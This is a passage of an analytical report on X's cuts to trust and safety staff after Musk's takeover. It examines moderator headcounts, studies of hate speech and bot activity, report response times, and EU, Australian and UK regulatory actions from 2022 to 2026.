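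### The gap with the reported contractor cuts

X's loss of 308 contract moderators is hard to reconcile with Platformer's report that Twitter cut about 4,400 of its 5,500 contractors in November 2022. Many of the 4,400 did other jobs, which can explain only part of the discrepancy. If all 2,613 contract moderators were among the 5,500, only 2,887 contractors did other work, so a cut of 4,400 must have included at least 1,513 moderators. The cut would also have left only 1,100 contractors of any kind, fewer than half the number of contract moderators that X reported in May 2023.

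The eSafety figures compare only two dates, so Twitter may have dismissed many moderators in November and replaced them by May without the figures showing it. But Irwin said in early January that Twitter had thousands of people moderating content, so most of the rehiring would have had to happen within eight weeks.

It seems more likely that the two sources counted different people. Most moderators worked for outsourcing firms, and Platformer's sources may have counted only contractors whom Twitter managed individually, such as the data scientist Melissa Ingle. Platformer's number, which Twitter never confirmed, may also have been too high. X's numbers could be wrong as well, and Irwin's statement is not an independent check on them because it also came from the company.

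### How reliable the figures are

eSafety published X's figures without verifying them, and it had reason to be wary of X's answers. It gave X 28 days to reply and then extended the deadline twice, to 57 days in all. X replied on 17 August 2023. eSafety found the answers to 14 questions inaccurate, significantly incomplete or irrelevant, according to its *Service Provider Notification to X Corp* (2024), the formal finding that X had broken the law. X supplied more information in October, and eSafety treated this as a mitigating factor. The notification does not list the 14 questions, so it does not settle whether any of them concerned staffing.

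The figures are also inconsistent. eSafety published a second breakdown of X's staff for May 2023, which adds up to 2,718 people, 131 fewer than the total in the table. With the lower number, the fall since the sale would be 33% instead of 30%.

These problems affect the totals more than the pattern, since an error of 131 would hardly change the finding that X had lost most of its engineers and kept most of its contract moderators. The figures were also unflattering to X, which makes deliberate distortion less likely. eSafety's *LOG 65 Document Set* (2024) records that in November 2023 X asked for time to seek an injunction against publication of the summary, the finding against the company, or both. eSafety published the summary and the finding in January 2024.

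### Moderator numbers since 2023

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report every six months on their moderation, including the size and language skills of their moderation teams. These reports have no figures for engineers or policy staff comparable to eSafety's, so only the number of moderators can be tracked beyond May 2023.

| Date | Moderators | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
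| 27 October 2022 | 2,720 | Employed and contract moderators worldwide |
| 31 May 2023 | 2,356 | Employed and contract moderators worldwide |
| Probably April 2024 | 1,849 | People in X's EU report, who also worked on non-EU matters |
| EU report on X's website in December 2025 | 1,275 | People in X's EU report, who also worked on non-EU matters |

The 1,849 figure comes from Social Media Today and is probably from the X report that led the European Commission to question the company in May 2024. The Commission said that X had cut its moderators by almost 20% since its previous report in October 2023 and had reduced its coverage of EU languages, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation*. If the figure is from that report, X had about 2,300 moderators in autumn 2023, close to the 2,356 it gave eSafety for May 2023. That would mean the moderation workforce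 was fairly stable for some months before shrinking again.

The figure of 1,275 is 53% below the number on the day of the sale, but the definition of a moderator may have changed. If it did not, most of the fall came after the period that eSafety examined. X's language table adds up to 1,275 and lists only EU languages as moderators' main languages, with English accounting for 1,117 people. Either X had no moderators whose main language was Arabic, Japanese or Turkish, or it left them out. The same report's table of moderators' experience adds up to 1,329 people. Of these, 422 had been in their role for less than a year, so X was still recruiting or reassigning moderators even as the total fell.

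A smaller audience could justify some of the reduction. Social Media Today (2026) reported that X's EU user numbers fell by about 15% in the second half of 2025. Worldwide, however, X still reported 550 million monthly users in May 2026, the same number Social Media Today had compared with the 1,849 moderators. By X's own count of users, the workload per moderator had risen. Outside estimates of its audience are much lower.

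X filed further reports in February and August 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The reports use a standard EU format that lists employed and outside moderators separately, so a change from the earlier totals could partly reflect the new way of counting. A Danish government research centre found in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026) that the February report showed no Danish-speaking moderators at X. The centre concluded that errors, gaps and inconsistent counting made platforms difficult to compare even in the new format.

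## What researchers and regulators found about the effects, 2022 to 2026

X's staff figures record which jobs the company cut, but they don't measure whether users then saw more abuse. On 23 November 2022, Musk claimed that after a brief spike, impressions of hate speech (the number of times users saw it) had fallen below their level before the sale. He did not explain how Twitter had identified hate speech, so researchers began counting it themselves.

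### The first counts

Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues built a list of 49 hateful words for *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), mostly from the vocabulary of Reddit forums known for hate. Three people rated each candidate word from 0 (not hateful) to 2 (always hateful), and a word needed a combined score of at least 4 to make the list. The team then collected tweets containing these words from five random five-minute windows on each day of 2022. A slur can appear in a joke between friends or in a complaint about abuse, so they ran the tweets through Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity. They kept only tweets that scored above 0.7 and dropped sexually explicit ones.

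The number of hateful tweets rose sharply after the sale, while the number of ordinary tweets, which researchers sampled by searching for the word "thing", stayed fairly stable.

The researchers also followed 195 users who had posted hate between 1 October and 29 November 2022. The share of hate in these users' daily tweets quadrupled immediately after the sale. It then fell, but still tended to exceed the highest levels of the month before.

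The fourfold rise does not apply to Twitter users in general and is probably too high even for the 195 users studied. The researchers found these users by sampling hateful tweets from both before and after the sale. When hate is more common in one period, such a sample includes more people whose own hateful posting peaked in that period, which exaggerates the difference between the two periods.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, found that the weekly number of antisemitic tweets rose by 106% after Musk bought Twitter.

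### The count to June 2023

The early counts could have reflected a brief burst of trolling, so Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, extended the period to cover January 2022 to 9 June 2023, roughly when Musk stopped being chief executive. They used the same method but excluded one common insult about intelligence, because people often used it without attacking any group. For comparison, they sampled posts containing "thing", "any" or "tell".

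The table shows their weekly averages, scaled up from the minutes they sampled. Each row for an individual slur leaves out the week with the most posts of that kind.

| Weekly average | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | about +50% |
| Posts with a transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | about +260% |
| Posts with a racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |
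| Posts with a homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Ordinary posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Likes on ordinary posts | 64.0 million | 84.6 million | +32% |

The rise in hateful posts lasted until at least May 2023. Even without the worst week, in April 2023, the increase is still 44%. The filter worked reasonably well. The researchers judged 44 of 100 random posts from before filtering to be clearly harmful, compared with 91 of 100 posts that passed the filter.

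The paper's figures for likes are inconsistent. The rise in likes on ordinary posts is 4% in the introduction and 24% in the results, while the paper's totals, shown in the table, imply 32%. The abstract describes a "doubling" of likes on hateful posts, but the increase given in the results is 70%. Likes on hateful posts grew faster than likes on ordinary posts whichever figures are right, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

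The contrast between 50% and 8% may also be too strong. The 8% includes reposts, which made up over half of the ordinary sample but only a fifth of the hateful one. The researchers excluded reposts when they counted likes, and dividing their total likes by average likes per post suggests that, excluding reposts, ordinary posts rose by about 23% and hateful posts still rose by about 50%.

The study measured the open use of English slurs, and its sample contained only about 3,000 hateful posts, or roughly 40 a week. It estimated 3,246 hateful posts a week, far fewer than the 225,000 a day that Tonneau and colleagues estimated across eight languages with human readers. The trend could have been different for coded or slur-free hate, and for hate in other languages, which account for more than two thirds of posts on the platform.

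### Bots and coordinated accounts

Musk had promised to defeat the spam bots. Hickey and colleagues looked for groups of accounts that were probably working together, testing whether they posted the same hashtags in the same order, shared the same unusual posts, or were active at the same times. Each test flagged around 4,000 accounts out of 3.1 million. The flagged accounts posted about as much after the sale as before, and the likes and reposts they received did not fall.

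These tests make mistakes, and one flagged the official account of the National Basketball Association. Two other measures suggested a possible increase in fake activity. A random sample of accounts looked more bot-like after the sale, although there was no significant change when the researchers gave more weight to accounts that posted often. Posts with tags for cryptocurrencies and stocks, which spammers favour, had been declining before the sale and rose after it. The study therefore does not support the claim that Musk reduced the number of bots, and it provides only weak evidence that he made the problem worse.

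### X's argument about reach

X responded to such counts by arguing that reach matters more than volume, which is reasonable in principle because a slur nobody reads does less harm than one a million people read. In March 2023 it cited an analysis by Sprinklr, a maker of social media monitoring software, which found that hateful tweets got 67% fewer impressions each than harmless tweets containing slurs. X later said that posts restricted by its visibility filtering had 81% less reach than unrestricted ones.

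Both figures compare two kinds of post at the same time, so neither can show that exposure to hate declined. If a hateful tweet gets 33 views for every 100 that a harmless one gets, that ratio stays the same even if views of both double or the number of hateful tweets triples. Restricted posts may also have had small audiences to begin with, in which case the restriction doesn't account for all of the 81%. Showing a decline would require comparing total impressions of hateful posts before and after the sale, counted in the same way. Musk's claim of November 2022 was about total impressions, but he published no method that would let anyone check it.

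Outsiders could not calculate the total either, because view counts for posts from before the sale were not available to them. Hickey and colleagues used likes instead. The average hateful post received 2.4 likes before the sale and 2.7 after it, a rise of about 13%. Total likes are the number of posts multiplied by the likes on each, so

1.50 × 1.13 ≈ 1.70,

or 70% more likes. Most of the increase came from there being more hateful posts, and each post did only slightly better than before.

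With 50% more hateful posts, total exposure stays level only if the average hateful post loses a third of its views. If a restriction does cut a post's reach by 81%, X would have had to restrict about 41% of all hateful posts to keep exposure level. This assumes that X restricted none before the sale. If it had already restricted some, the share would have to be higher.

Likes are an imperfect stand-in for views. Across posts from 2023, the two had a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 would mean that posts ranked in the same order on both measures. The relationship may have been different in 2022. If people who enjoy slurs became more active, likes could rise without a larger audience. The study is also a poor test of the labels that Twitter introduced on 24 April 2023, because its data end less than seven weeks later. It does count against Musk's earlier claims, because the likes on hateful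 posts did not indicate a shrinking audience.

### How quickly the company answered reports

Counts of posts depend on users as well as moderators, so the response times that X reported to the Australian regulator eSafety are a more direct measure of the staff's work. The median time to respond to a report of a hateful tweet rose from 10 hours before the sale to 12 hours after it. For direct messages, it rose from 16 hours to 28.

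Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety commissioner, said that the reduction in safety staff "coincided with" the slower responses, according to The New Daily's *eSafety commissioner accuses Elon Musk of making X 'more toxic'* (2024). This wording is suitably careful because it does not claim that the cuts caused the delays. She also said that users waited "up to 28 hours" for a response about a direct message. If 28 hours was the median, that understates the problem, because half of the reports took longer.

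X's decisions on the reports changed much less. It upheld 0.86% of reports of hate before the sale and 0.75% afterwards, a relative fall of about an eighth, but more than 99% of reports failed in both periods. The small change suggests that reviewers did not abandon the rules, though they may have applied them more loosely. If more of the reported posts were hateful after the sale, a steady rate of upheld reports would mean that moderators were failing to act on more of them.

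X also told eSafety that it removed roughly 917,300 tweets under its hateful conduct policy between December 2022 and May 2023, according to iTnews' *X unbanned 6103 Aussie accounts after takeover*. Twitter Blue subscribers had posted about 17,000 of them. The total is about 5,000 a day worldwide, or some 2% of the daily number of hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues estimated for September 2022. The two figures use different definitions of hate, and X's excludes posts that it restricted but left up.

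### Whether the cuts were the cause

Hateful posts were already increasing just before Musk bought Twitter, and the fourfold spike came immediately after the sale. The staff cuts came later, so they could not have started the increase. The first mass layoffs were on 4 November, eight days after the sale, and largely spared front-line moderators. The contractor cuts followed on 12 November. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users expected Musk to relax the rules and acted accordingly, which fits the timing better.

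The cuts are a more plausible reason why hate stayed high through the winter and spring, but several other things happened in the same months:

- **Restored accounts.** Media reports put the number of suspended accounts that Twitter reinstated at more than 62,000 worldwide. The company did not place the accounts it told eSafety about under any additional scrutiny, according to the eSafety Commissioner, who understood that X's figures covered Australia alone.
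- **Political events.** The US midterm elections fell on 8 November 2022. The worst week for hate in the whole study came in April 2023, during a boycott of the beer brand Bud Light over an advertisement with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender woman.
- **Weaker rules.** Twitter deleted its explicit protections for transgender people in April 2023. Transphobic slurs had the largest increase of the three kinds, but the boycott and the rule change came in the same month, so the weekly averages cannot separate them.

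Musk restored accounts and weakened rules, so hate might have risen even if every employee had stayed. A full department would have had to apply the new rules and could not have kept the restored accounts off the site. Because both decisions were Musk's, they do not clear the new management of responsibility.

In their 2023 paper, Hickey and colleagues called the loss of the workers who normally removed bots a likely explanation for the rise in most types of bot. They also gave two reasons for doubt. They scored all the accounts after the sale, when some bots from earlier in the year had already disappeared, which would understate how common bots were in the earlier period. The proportion of bots would also rise if people left Twitter while bots stayed, even if nobody created new ones.

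The slower responses have the most direct link to staffing, since Twitter had 13% fewer moderators by the end of May 2023 and far fewer engineers to route reports to them. But an increase in hateful posts would probably also have produced more reports, which would have slowed responses even without the cuts. X's figures cannot show how much of the delay came from each cause.

A better test would compare languages in which Twitter lost many moderators with languages in which it lost few. The change of owner affected both groups, so if the cuts mattered, hate should have risen more in the first. But X has not published how many moderators worked in each language before the sale, and both Hickey studies cover only English.

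### What European regulators have decided

The European Commission, which can legally demand internal data that researchers cannot get, opened a formal investigation of X on 18 December 2023. According to IT-Online, the investigation included X's system for users to report illegal content and its measures against such content. These parts of the case are the closest to the work of the staff who left.

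The Commission has so far ruled on other matters. Its preliminary findings of July 2024 concerned misleading design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first decision against any company for breaking the Digital Services Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists among the breaches a paid check mark that exposed users to impersonation and other scams, and an advertising archive that outsiders could not properly search. The third breach was that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data, which undermined research into risks within the EU, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

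None of the three breaches was for employing too few moderators. The check mark breach is the most closely connected to the department's history, because Roth's team had warned about impersonation before the launch. The breach over data helps explain why the evidence on hate is so limited. Hickey and colleagues lost access to Twitter's data during their research and had to use smaller samples of ordinary posts from December 2022 onwards.

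In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to correct the breaches, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X is still contesting the fine at the EU's General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case, arguing that the Commission had overreached by regulating American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the decision.

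In January 2026, the European Commission widened its 2023 investigation of X to look further at the systems that choose which posts users see. By early December, almost three years after the investigation began, the Commission had announced no decision on whether X does enough against illegal posts. Ireland's media regulator is separately investigating X's complaints procedures in the EU. In June 2026, Musk was trying to halt that investigation in the Irish High Court, according to The Irish Times' *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has 'decisive influence' over X* (2026).

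In October 2026 the British communications regulator Ofcom (2026) announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terrorist content. According to the trade publication Telecompaper, X had become faster at reviewing such posts, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively it took down illegal ones. X can review reports quickly and still make the wrong decisions, so the slower responses that eSafety found in 2023 were only one possible problem.

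### The wider profession

Other technology companies were also cutting safety staff in these years. For *The End of Trust and Safety?*, Moran, Schafer and colleagues (2025) interviewed trust and safety workers about the upheaval in their industry. They place it in the context of layoffs across technology companies between 2021 and 2023, and of criticism from politicians and technology executives.

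Musk may have made it easier for executives at other companies to cut trust and safety teams by showing that a large platform could keep running afterwards. But some of those companies' layoffs came before he bought Twitter, and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic had their own financial reasons to shrink. Researchers can learn from interviews how people in the profession experienced these years, but not how many of the jobs lost at other companies would have survived without Twitter's example.
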